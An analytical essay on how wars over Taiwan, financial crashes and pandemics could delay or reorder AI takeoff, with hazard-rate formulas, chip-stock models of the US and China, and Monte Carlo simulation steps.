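Progress in AI raises share prices and makes lenders more willing to finance data centers. If that borrowing grew large enough to put a country in the business red zone, a banking crisis would become much more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leave out this feedback. They assume that a severe depression occurs every 200 years and has an even chance of delaying AGI past 2043.

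In a forecast, however, the risk of a crash should depend on debt and share prices rather than directly on what AI can do. Highly capable AI might earn enough to repay the loans, while weaker AI could disappoint investors who had paid for something better. The risk should also fall after a crash, once companies have stopped borrowing so heavily.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AI and better biotechnology to lower the risk from natural pandemics and raise the risk from engineered ones. They put the chance that either kind derails AGI by 2043 at 10 percent, or about 0.5 percent a year, which is twice the historical rate of epidemics as intense as the 1918 influenza.

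Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups than about governments, because governments have to fear retaliation and infections among their own people. He reasons that if AI let anyone create and release a deadly virus, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Producing and delivering biological weapons has been a serious obstacle for such groups so far, though a disease that spreads well by itself would require less production and delivery. The rate of such attacks therefore depends on how capable AI is, who can use it, and how good its safeguards are.

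AI could also unsettle markets through its discoveries. For example, if an AI found a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects online banking, customers might rush to withdraw their money before thieves could exploit it. It's very hard to estimate how often that would happen, so it's probably best to widen the range for a financial crash rather than add a separate shock.

### Feedbacks that lower the risk

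AI might make some wars less likely. Sarah Kreps argues in the same RAND collection that crises mostly escalate because governments misread each other, and that AI could help them predict how a rival would react. Fearon is skeptical about such predictions. He thinks there is so little data on great-power wars that it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts were better than existing ones. But he expects AI to favor defenders in conventional war, since attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. Fear of hidden cyberattacks could also make generals less confident that a complicated invasion would go as planned.

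Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for rivals to cooperate. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the severity of an AI disaster has no effect on when a country deploys AGI, because waiting doesn't make the world any safer when a rival may deploy anyway. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that holds back from a first strike avoids retaliation. Fear of an AI disaster may therefore do little to delay deployment until each country can check that the other is also waiting.

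The rising state can also give up some of its advantage to avoid an attack. Fearon's 1995 paper mentions the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The leading AI country could offer its rivals chips or access to its models. It would have to hand over something it couldn't easily take back, because a promise of future access would have the same commitment problem.

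### A hazard rate that grows with AI

To include these feedbacks, a forecaster can let the hazard rate rise during takeoff:

h = h₀ × (1 + k × a)

Here h₀ is the rate just before takeoff, and a measures how far takeoff has progressed, from 0 at its start to 1 at its end. The growth term, k, determines how much AI changes the rate. It is zero for a shock that AI does not affect and negative if AI makes the shock less likely. If k is 9, the rate at the end is ten times the rate at the start.

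The total risk is the sum of the rate over the whole takeoff:

H = ∫ h dt

The probability of at least one shock is then 1 − exp(−H). If the rate stays at 2 percent a year throughout a two-year takeoff, H is 0.04 and the probability is 3.9 percent. If k is 9 and progress is steady, the rate averages 11 percent a year, H is 0.22 and the probability is 19.7 percent.

Under this formula, a faster takeoff is safer because AI spends less time at each level. If the same takeoff lasted one year, H would be 0.11 and the probability 10.4 percent. But a faster takeoff also gives rivals more reason to panic, which could raise the yearly rate. If the rate were 5 percent a year in a two-year takeoff and 10 percent in a one-year takeoff, H would be 0.10 in both cases, so the total risk would be the same.

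The table extends this example to a six-month takeoff and to other assumptions about how the yearly rate responds to speed.

| Yearly rate when takeoff is twice as fast | Two-year takeoff | One-year takeoff | Six-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.5% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Doubles | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Quadruples | 9.5% | 18.1% | 33.0% |

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage disagree about this. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments can't tell how advanced their rivals are, so a quick and fairly open race would be safer. Her view fits the first row. Brundage thinks speed causes crises, because companies and countries cut corners on safety and governments can't keep up. If that effect is strong enough, the third row is closer to the truth.

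Preventive war theory partly supports Brundage's side, since Fearon's condition is easier to meet when power shifts quickly. But an attack also takes time to prepare. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, while a sudden jump might not. Suppose a rival needs three months before it can attack, and the yearly rate of attack doubles each time takeoff speed doubles. The risk of an attack is then 8.4 percent for a two-year takeoff and 4.9 percent for a six-month one. Preventive war may therefore be most likely when takeoff is fast enough to alarm a rival but still leaves it time to attack.

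A stalled takeoff can be dangerous for the same reason. If a chip shortage stops progress for a year when the rate of war has reached 10 percent a year, the delay gives a war more time to start and adds 0.10 to H.

### Choosing the growth term

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so k cannot be measured directly. The closest precedents may be the Soviet Union in 1949 and China in 1964, which both acquired nuclear weapons without a preventive attack by a rival that already had them. Two cases without a war are very weak evidence, because they are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with any chance of war up to 78 percent per case. AI might also shift power more or less than nuclear weapons did.

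Sabotage has been more common than preventive war between great powers, so it needs its own rate. For example, a forecaster might assume a 20 percent annual chance of serious sabotage during takeoff and a 5 percent chance that it leads to war, which would add about 1 percentage point to the annual chance of war. Most sabotage would cause a small delay without a war, and a simulation that included only wars would leave out those delays.

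The rate also needs an upper limit. If it started at 2 percent a year and doubled with every doubling of effective compute, it would exceed 2,000 percent a year after ten doublings. War would then start within 18 days on average, which no evidence supports. The formula above avoids this because *a* cannot exceed 1.

Forecasters could ask experts on China or nuclear strategy for the probability of war in a year when AI does all AI research and in an otherwise similar year when it doesn't. The ratio of the corresponding rates estimates how much AI changes the risk of war. Asking for both probabilities is safer than adding a growth term to an existing forecast of war over Taiwan, since the people who made that forecast may have already considered AI.

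Until better estimates exist, a mixture of values reflects the uncertainty better than a single value. The weights below are judgments. They are higher for small effects because of nuclear deterrence and RAND's assessment, but they allow for the possibility that leaders panic.

| Growth term k | Rate at the end of takeoff, starting from 2% | Chance of war in a one-year takeoff | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
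| 0 | 2% a year | 2.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% a year | 3.9% | 35% |
| 9 | 20% a year | 10.4% | 15% |

The weighted average is about 4 percent, twice the figure for a fixed rate. This is still well below the 21 percent chance of a war starting in the twelve years before takeoff, if takeoff begins in 2038. But leaders could become alarmed years before takeoff. If their fears raised the rate from 2 to 3 percent a year for the last five years before takeoff, H would rise by 0.05, more than twice what the growth term adds on average during a one-year takeoff.

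## Disruptions that change which country or company leads

A war or a crash rarely delays every country and company equally. Suppose an American laboratory would fully automate AI research in January 2030 and a Chinese one in March. If a shock delays the American laboratory by a year and the Chinese one not at all, the Chinese laboratory reaches the milestone first, only two months after the American one would have.

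More generally, if the leader would arrive at time T₁ and its rival at T₂, and a shock delays them by D₁ and D₂, the milestone arrives at

min(T₁ + D₁, T₂ + D₂)

The rival overtakes the leader if the leader's delay, D₁, exceeds the rival's delay, D₂, by more than the original lead, T₂ − T₁. The worldwide delay is at most that lead plus D₂, so when the race is close, even a disaster that delays only the leader barely changes the worldwide date.

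A simulation that stores only the first arrival in each run will not show such reversals, so it should store an arrival date for every country or company it covers. The forecaster can then report when the milestone is first reached, how often each country or company reaches it first, and by how many months.

### Who has the chips

Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The United States still gets almost all of its new chips from Taiwan.

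Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on whether they count smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out both and finds that Chinese customers owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 percent interval: 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14 percent of the world's stock.

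| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | Likely effect of a war over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million | Production continues, but without foreign parts |
| Bought legally from abroad | 0.46 million | Chips keep working, deliveries stop |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | Chips keep working, smuggling gets harder |
| Rented in other countries | 1.03 million | Access could end within days |

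A second estimate by ChinaTalk, based on how much computing Chinese models need, also came to 2.8 million. The agreement depends on the second estimate's assumption that only 20 percent of the chips are in use at any time. At 40 percent, that estimate would be 1.4 million.

More than a third of this computing power is outside China, so the United States and its allies could cut it off. A war over Taiwan would therefore probably widen America's lead at first.

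### What China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Those chips are equivalent to 0.88 million Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million.

The main limit is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips this year use slower memory instead, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Even that figure may be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making this memory in volume yet.

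The memory shortage is already affecting buyers. Huawei and its rival Cambricon have sharply raised their AI chip prices, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has also told some customers to find their own memory, and that smugglers bring it in through Hong Kong.

Chinese factories are better able to supply the logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, will go from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough that SMIC would no longer limit Huawei's production. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that SMIC takes eight months to get from a bare wafer to a finished Huawei chip, compared with about three months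 for similar chips at TSMC.

If Huawei can use only Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects it to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than this year. On optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Huawei's next chip is due three quarters early, but a better design wouldn't fix the memory shortage. Counting in H100-equivalents also overstates how useful Huawei's chips are, because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

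### A two-country model

After a halt in Taiwan, each country has the chips it already owns, S, plus whatever it can still add each year, f. If both flows are constant, the American stock after t years is S_US + f_US × t, and the Chinese stock is S_CN + f_CN × t. They are equal when

t = (S_US − S_CN) / (f_CN − f_US)

The leader's larger stock keeps it ahead at first, but the country with the larger flow after the disruption eventually leads. China can catch up with America only if its surviving flow is larger.

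If production in Taiwan stopped at the start of 2027, the world would have about 50 million H100-equivalents, assuming the recent growth rate continued until then. The United States would have 36 million and China 5 million, though the Chinese figure is probably too high given how little Huawei made in 2026. The United States added about 22 million during 2026. If an invasion reduced its supply to 5 percent of that, it would still add 1.1 million a year, slightly more than Huawei's entire output.

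China can catch up only if its output grows. If it grows at a continuous rate g, China adds f_CN × (exp(g × t) − 1) / g over t years. The earliest possible crossover comes from assuming that America gets no new chips at all:

t = ln(1 + g × (S_US − S_CN) / f_CN) / g

If Chinese output starts at 1 million a year and doubles every year, g is 0.693 and t is 4.5 years. This path reaches almost 12 million in 2030, near the bottom of Epoch AI's optimistic range. The table adds the American chips back in.

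| New American chips | New Chinese chips | China's stock overtakes America's after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million a year | 1 million a year | Never |
| 1.1 million a year | 1 million a year, doubling every year | 4.7 years |
| Recover to 22 million a year over five years, then stay there | 1 million a year, doubling every year | 6.4 years |
| 1.1 million a year | 1 million a year, growing fivefold every year | 2.5 years |

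The second and third rows are the most useful for a forecast. The last row requires China to be making more than 50 million H100-equivalents a year by mid-2029, far above anything Epoch AI considers possible. Chip retirement slightly helps the country with fewer chips. If 5 percent of chips go out of use each year, the crossover in the second row comes after 4.5 years.

A country that overtakes another in chips can still have worse AI, because the other country did more research during the years it had more chips. If both countries start with equally good software, and software progress depends on the square root of computing power (λ = 0.5 in Ord's equation), China's software in the second row catches up only after about seven and a half years, unless China copies or steals American work. A halt in Taiwan is therefore unlikely to give China the lead if takeoff comes within three or four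 years, but it could if takeoff comes a decade later.

If the war came later, in 2030, and Nvidia was by then making 100 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly what Epoch AI expects for 2028, the United States would need to keep about a fifth of its usual share to match the optimistic forecast of Huawei's output. That seems likely if chip factories and packaging plants outside Taiwan open on schedule.

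### Who would gain from a war over Taiwan

The argument that China would gain relies on its chip factories being on its own territory. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States could hardly stop them without bombing them, which it might not do in a war that wasn't mainly about AI. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* covers a more extreme theory, that China would invade Taiwan to destroy its chip industry. China would be unlikely to gain working factories by invading, because TSMC's depend on foreign suppliers.

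The argument that America would keep its lead rests on China's own dependence on foreign chips. The Taiwan essay predicts that during a war the United States would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. America would still have TSMC's Arizona factory and whatever Intel can make. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, although this estimate covers the whole economy, not just AI. If each side disabled the other's factories, America's larger stock of chips would matter even more.

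AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also expects computing power to decide the race in America's favor, but partly because TSMC depends on American and allied equipment and so belongs to the American sphere of influence. That part of the argument no longer applies if the factories are gone. The existing stock of computing power is a better reason to expect an American lead after an invasion, though it weakens every year.

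China might gain more from a settlement than from a war. In the Taiwan essay's scenario, China blockades Taiwan or seizes outlying islands to extract concessions, such as looser export controls or access to technology from TSMC and ASML. An American government that didn't expect much from AI might not see these as large concessions.

The model shows how large the effect could be. In one scenario, Taiwan's factories keep working, the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and China gets to buy a third of all new chips. After two years, 84 percent of the world's AI chips are less than two years old, so China's share of the total has risen from 10 to about 30 percent. Worldwide computing power has grown as fast as before, so a forecast that counts only destroyed factories and missing chips would show no disruption.

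Export controls could also fail without a settlement. *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* argues that TSMC's chips would be hard to keep from China in a crisis because they are small, valuable and easy to send through countries such as Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

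### A simulation in which China catches up

The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) includes a short program that simulates an AI race between the two imaginary companies from AI 2027, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. OpenBrain has nine times as much computing power as DeepCent in May 2025. An invasion of Taiwan then cuts OpenBrain's flow of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18, while DeepCent's computing power keeps growing fivefold a year. Each company also receives its domestic rivals' chips, which multiplies its computing power by 2.5. In January 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, which raises DeepCent's accumulated progress to OpenBrain's level.

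In one version, progress depends on the square root of computing power, and OpenBrain keeps a three-month lead if the invasion happens in March 2026 or an eight-month lead if it happens in November. In the other, progress is proportional to computing power, and the companies finish at about the same time in late 2028 if the invasion happens in November. Both dates have passed without an invasion, but the program can still show which assumptions matter.

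The most important assumption is DeepCent's growth. The post predicts that both countries would depend on domestic chips after an invasion, but the program reduces only the American flow. If that flow falls 18-fold in November 2026, DeepCent overtakes OpenBrain in computing power after about 13 months. If the invasion also cuts DeepCent's flow by two thirds, which is roughly the foreign share of China's computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate, overtaking OpenBrain takes about 22 months. If DeepCent's remaining flow then doubles every year instead of growing fivefold, DeepCent never catches up.

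The theft matters much less when progress is proportional to computing power. In that case, DeepCent finishes only about a month later without the theft, because it does so much of its computing near the end. The post is right that an invasion could erase an American lead, but the post's timing depends almost entirely on a growth rate far higher than Chinese factories are achieving.

### Companies in a crash

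A country keeps the chips it already has when new deliveries stop, but a company that rents its chips can lose them when it runs out of money. A large stock of chips therefore protects a laboratory only if the laboratory or its parent company owns them.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind was using about a third of Google's total, and OpenAI, which rents its chips, was using slightly more than DeepMind. If a crash forced OpenAI to give up a third of its computing power, it would fall well behind DeepMind even if Google bought nothing. Google could also double DeepMind's computing power by giving it less than half of Google's remaining chips, though Google would lose cloud customers and revenue.

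New chip supply also favors Google. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026. Some laboratories that need outside money could still do well if their investors kept funding them and falling rents let them replace expensive contracts with cheaper ones. Long contracts would also delay any change in the ranking.

If a laboratory failed, the worldwide pace of AI progress might change little, since competitors could use its chips and hire its researchers. Some knowledge would be lost in the move, and a half-finished training run might be worthless to its new owner. A crash in American AI could also help China, especially if it coincided with a war. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a scenario in which economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble and China becomes the leader by 2030. But a reply to the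 post points out that a halt in trade between the two countries could hold back AI in both.

### How a narrower lead changes the pace

A country or company that is far ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American company slows down to do this. Another reply to *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* warns that if China had about as much computing power as the United States, neither country would have "a lead to burn" if its AI turned out to be misaligned.

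Racing of this kind would offset part of the delay from a shock. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and plans to use half its lead for caution, so it reaches a milestone six months later than it could. A shock then delays the leader by nine months and its rival by one, which reduces the lead to four months. If the leader still uses half its lead for caution, it pauses for only two months. It reaches the milestone five months later than planned instead of nine, and has less time for safety work.

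The effect could be smaller if safety measures place little burden on AI developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the burden is too small to affect who wins. A leader would then have little reason to drop the measures when its lead shrank, although its executives might do so anyway if they believed that even a week's delay mattered.

A narrow lead could also slow both sides down. Two countries that each see an even chance of losing have more reason to agree to a joint slowdown than a country that expects to win, though they would need a way to check each other's data centers. A close race might instead lead one of them to consider a preventive war. In simulation runs where the lead falls below six months, a forecaster could have the leader shorten its pause in most cases and delay both countries by a year or more in a minority.

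## Adding shocks to a takeoff forecast

A forecaster who has a baseline, hazard rates and delays can combine them in three ways. The quickest is to multiply the baseline probability by the chance that no shock derails AI development. Another is to average separate forecasts for worlds with and without each shock. The most thorough is to simulate thousands of histories in which shocks occur at random times.

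### Multiplying by the chance of no derailment

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiply ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Three of the ten concern shocks:

- War: they see a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75 percent chance that such a war would push AI past the deadline. That leaves a 70 percent chance of no derailment.
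- Pandemics: they give a 95 percent chance that natural pandemics don't derail AI and the same for engineered ones, or 90 percent together.
- Depression: they see a 10 percent chance of one in 20 years and assume that half of depressions would derail AI, which leaves 95 percent.

The chance of avoiding all three is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.60

Over 20 years, this corresponds to a hazard rate of about 2.6 percent a year. The other seven factors multiply to about 0.7 percent, and the shocks reduce this to the final estimate of 0.4 percent. The estimate is therefore low mostly because of doubts about software, hardware and regulation. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only a 16 percent chance that running such an AI will cost less than $25 an hour.

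Readers can easily check the method and replace any number they disagree with. But critics pointed out that the factors may not fit together. The 70 percent for war relies heavily on the danger to Taiwan's chip factories, although an earlier factor already assumes a massive expansion of chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders called this a great criticism and said their odds might rely too much on where factories are today.

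A forecaster can multiply the factors in any order, as long as each probability is conditional on the factors before it. Suppose the chance of a war is 30 percent, and chip production expands in 60 percent of worlds without a war but in only 10 percent of worlds with one. The chance of peace and expansion together is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. Starting with expansion gives the same answer, because expansion happens in 45 percent of worlds, and 93 percent of those are peaceful. A forecaster who multiplies the 45 percent by the original 70 percent gets 31.5 percent, which is too low because the 45 percent already includes the effect of war on chip production.

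Another objection was that if the technical steps succeed only just before 2043, a war would have hardly any time to derail them. Sanders replied that the shocks come earlier. The forecast multiplies the chance that AI would arrive without any derailment by the chance that nothing derails a world that was otherwise on track. This makes sense, but it is harder to reconcile with the paper's argument that AGI itself raises the risk of war. Sanders answered that expensive early AGI would probably exist well before the cheap, widely useful kind.

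Critics also argued that wars and depressions shouldn't be treated as failures, because they make AI harder but not impossible to build. Sanders replied that the factors already measure the chance of a delay past 2043, and that most wars, pandemics and depressions wouldn't cause one. He expected AI to arrive near the end of the period if it arrived by 2043 at all, so even a moderate delay would push it past the deadline.

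This is a good defense of the 0.60 in its original setting, but it also means other forecasters can't reuse the number. Suppose a forecast gives an 80 percent chance of a milestone before 2043, with only 10 percentage points of that in the last five years. Multiplying by 0.60 gives 48 percent. But a war that caused a five-year delay could push only those last 10 points past the deadline, so even if the war were certain, the chance would still be 70 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the odds of derailment substantially. For a deadline of 2100, they raise the combined factor to 0.84 (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98), because AI could be delayed by decades and still arrive in time.

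One critic added that an international race, discoveries by an expensive early AGI or an investment boom could also each put AI back on track. If each has a 5 percent chance, the probability of success by 2043 rises from 0.4 percent to 14 percent. At 1 percent each, it rises to about 3 percent. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable. When the baseline probability is very small, unlikely favorable events can affect the forecast more than all the shocks together.

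Multiplication works best as a rough check on a forecast with one deadline. It can't show how late AI would be, since missing the deadline by one month counts the same as missing it by twenty years.

### Mixing forecasts for different worlds

A mixture keeps the whole range of dates. The forecaster lists worlds that don't overlap and that cover every possibility, makes a forecast for each, and weights it by the probability of that world:

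P(milestone by t) = sum of P(world) × P(milestone by t in that world)

The table below uses the earlier rates of 5 percent a year for a blockade of Taiwan and 7 percent for a crash in AI investment, and treats the two as independent. The chances of reaching the milestone are hypothetical.

| World over the next five years | Probability of this world | Chance of the milestone within five years | Product |
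|---|---|---|---|
| No blockade or crash | 54.9% | 60% | 32.9% |
| Blockade only | 15.6% | 40% | 6.2% |
| Crash only | 23.0% | 45% | 10.4% |
| Blockade and crash | 6.5% | 25% | 1.6% |

The products add up to 51 percent, compared with 60 percent for a forecast without shocks. Repeating the calculation for every year gives the full distribution.

Forecasters should combine the probabilities of different scenarios rather than average their dates. If a milestone has an 80 percent chance of arriving in 2032 and a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2040, the average date is between 2033 and 2034, but the median is 2032.

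Mixing lets different people supply different parts of the forecast. Specialists on China can estimate the chance of a blockade, and AI researchers can estimate how one would affect AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions of this kind, such as how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They also want independent groups to stress-test the most influential takeoff models.

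But conditional forecasts can misstate how much a war would delay takeoff. People who imagine a war between the United States and China may also assume that fast AI progress caused it. They could then forecast an earlier takeoff with a war than without one, even if they think war slows AI down. To measure the delay, a forecaster should compare when takeoff would happen in the same world with and without the war.

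The number of worlds also grows quickly. With five shocks that each happen or don't, there are 32 worlds. If each shock can come early, late or not at all, there are 243. A mixture works well for one or two shocks, but a simulation is easier for more.

### Where jump models come from

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and the forecast was wrong. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes this forecast and develops a model of AI research that includes randomness, so it gives a range of dates for an intelligence explosion instead of a single date. The model can represent a war or a financial crash only if its randomness includes sudden jumps.

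The standard way to do this comes from finance. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, separated "normal" changes in a share price, which are small and continuous, from "abnormal" ones, which follow important news. The news arrives at random times, and each piece multiplies the price by a random amount. With slightly different symbols, the equation is

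dS/S = (m − h × k) dt + s dW + dq

Here S is the price, m is its average growth rate, s dW is the continuous noise and dq is the change from jumps. Jumps occur at a hazard rate of h and change the price by a fraction k on average, so k is −0.3 if the average jump cuts the price by 30 percent.

The term h × k prevents double counting by making growth between jumps faster than average if most jumps are losses. Suppose AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year over a long period that included shocks, which had a hazard rate of 5 percent a year and each removed 30 percent of it. The continuous growth rate between shocks was then 0.916 + 0.015 = 0.931, or about 2.54-fold a year, so a simulation that adds such shocks should start from 2.54. The correction is small here but grows with the size and frequency of the losses.

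Merton also showed that traders who sell options and hedge with a method that assumes smooth prices usually earn slightly more than they expected, but lose heavily when the price jumps. Assuming more continuous noise doesn't solve the problem in general. Similarly, a smooth takeoff forecast can look accurate for years before a war makes it badly wrong, and widening its range is a poor substitute for adding jumps.

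Economists then applied jumps to whole economies, mainly to explain why shares had earned so much more than safe government debt. After inflation, American shares returned about 7 percent a year from 1889 to 1978, while government bills returned less than 1 percent. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a rare crash to a standard growth model. In one version, a crash halves output, and an annual crash probability of between 0.02 and 0.4 percent is enough to explain the gap. In the model, investors demand high returns because they fear a crash, even if none happens for decades. An AI trend fitted to years without a shock can likewise understate the risk of one.

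In Rietz's model, a crash lowers the level of output but not its later growth rate. If output halved, an economy growing at the historical American rate would need about 38 years to return to its old level.

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted 60 disasters in which output per person fell by at least 15 percent, among 35 countries over 100 years. That is a probability of about 1.7 percent per country per year. The average fall was 29 percent and the largest 64 percent. In 10 of the 60 cases, output per person fell by at least 45 percent, so a simulation that gave every disaster the average size would miss the worst ones.

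Barro excluded five declines that followed wars, including a 28 percent fall in American output from 1944 to 1947. The government was buying fewer weapons, but consumer spending didn't fall. A forecaster of AI also has to decide which declines to count, because a fall in total chip sales might not reduce the supply of AI chips.

Barro treated each loss as instant and permanent. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) drops both assumptions and uses more than a century of data on consumer spending in 24 countries. It finds that an average disaster lasts about six years and reduces consumption by about 30 percent, and that consumption later recovers roughly half of that loss. The permanent loss varies widely. It was about 7 percent for France after the Second World War and 48 percent for South Korea after the wars of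 the 1940s and 1950s.

Averaging the paths of many disasters is misleading because some countries are already recovering while others are still declining. This makes the average decline look shallower and more permanent than the decline in a typical disaster. A simulation should therefore draw a separate loss and recovery for each run rather than apply the average path to all of them.

These figures measure national economies, so they can't replace estimates for AI chips or research. The structure is more useful than the numbers because it lets a forecaster set the frequency, size, duration and recovery of a shock separately.

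### The steps of a simulation

1. Draw a baseline path. Choose a start date, a length of takeoff and a growth rate of computing power from the baseline forecast, after removing any allowance for shocks that it already contains.
2. Draw the shock times. For a shock with a constant hazard rate h, pick a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculate −ln(U)/h. At 5 percent a year, a U of 0.98 puts the shock about five months away, while a U of 0.4 puts it 18 years away, after most takeoffs have ended. Draw again from the time of each shock to find the next one. If the rate rises as AI improves, check for a shock month by month instead.
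3. Cut the inputs. Draw the severity of the shock and reduce the supply of new chips, the installed stock, investment or research hours accordingly.
4. Let the inputs recover. Draw how much returns and how long it takes, separately for each input.
5. Record the new date of each milestone, for every country or company in the model. Then run the same path without the shocks. The difference between the dates is the capability delay.

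The computer then repeats these steps thousands of times. Modeling rare shocks takes many runs. If an invasion happens in 2 percent of runs, a simulation with 1,000 runs contains only about 20 invasions, too few to show the range of possible delays. A simulation with 10,000 runs contains about 200.

A recent takeoff model shows how a single run works. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability with an index, F, that goes from 0 when AI can automate machine learning engineering to 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The index grows according to

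dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is a laboratory's computing power, x is the share it uses for research, and φ(F) is how productive research is at capability level F. Computing power doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive over the 18-month takeoff.

As in Ord's equation with a λ of 0.5, takeoff ends once the square root of research computing, added up over time, reaches a fixed total. In this case, the total equals about 31.7 months of research at the starting amount of computing power. Suppose the supply of new chips stops for a year, beginning in month 6:

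- By month 6, the laboratory has done 7.2 months' worth of the research.
- During the halt, its computing power stays at twice the starting amount, so research runs at 1.41 times the starting rate and adds 17.0 months' worth.
- The remaining 7.5 months' worth takes another 4.6 months after chip supplies resume and computing power grows again.

Takeoff ends after 22.6 months instead of 18. If the same halt began in month 17, it would delay the end by about one day, because takeoff would be almost over. A simulation therefore needs the date of each shock, not just the number of shocks.

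### Shocks that arrive together

Nakamura and colleagues also provide a simple way to link shocks across countries. In their model, a worldwide disaster has a 3.7 percent chance of beginning each year, and each country then has a 62.3 percent chance of entering it. In years when no worldwide disaster begins, a country has only a 0.6 percent chance of entering a disaster on its own. The overall rate is 2.8 percent a year. An article on their research published by CEPR, a European network of economists, gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 percent, which shows how much such rates can change between versions of the same study.

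A takeoff simulation can use a war over Taiwan in place of the worldwide disaster. Suppose a blockade has a hazard rate of 5 percent a year and causes a crash in AI investment 60 percent of the time. Blockades then account for 3 percentage points of the 7 percent annual rate for crashes, so the rate for crashes from other causes should be 4 percent. Leaving it at 7 percent would count the crashes caused by blockades twice.

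| Over five years | Independent shocks | Linked shocks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one shock | 45% | 36% |
| Both a blockade and a crash | 7% | 15% |

When the shocks are linked rather than independent, more runs have no shock, but the share with both shocks more than doubles. The median date might therefore move less than it would with independent shocks, and the latest dates might move more.

Forecasters shouldn't simply add the delays together, though. If a blockade cuts chip supply to 10 percent of normal and a crash cuts demand to 50 percent, companies still receive 10 percent. The crash doesn't reduce deliveries further until supply recovers to half its normal level. A simulation can handle this overlap by using, for each month, the smaller of the number of chips factories can deliver and the number customers can afford. The crash could still do great damage later by leaving chipmakers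 without the money to build new factories.

### A worked forecast

The example below uses takeoff lengths of nine months, two years and seven years, weighted at 30, 30 and 40 percent. The weights come from Lifland's December 2025 forecast, which gave a 30 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60 percent chance of doing so in under three years. The seven-year case represents the slow tail. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model's forecasts for the takeoff period studied in the paper have medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

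| Length without shocks | Weight | Chance of a shock at 5% a year | Chance of a shock at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 30% | 3.7% | 17% |
| 2 years | 30% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 7 years | 40% | 29.5% | 83% |
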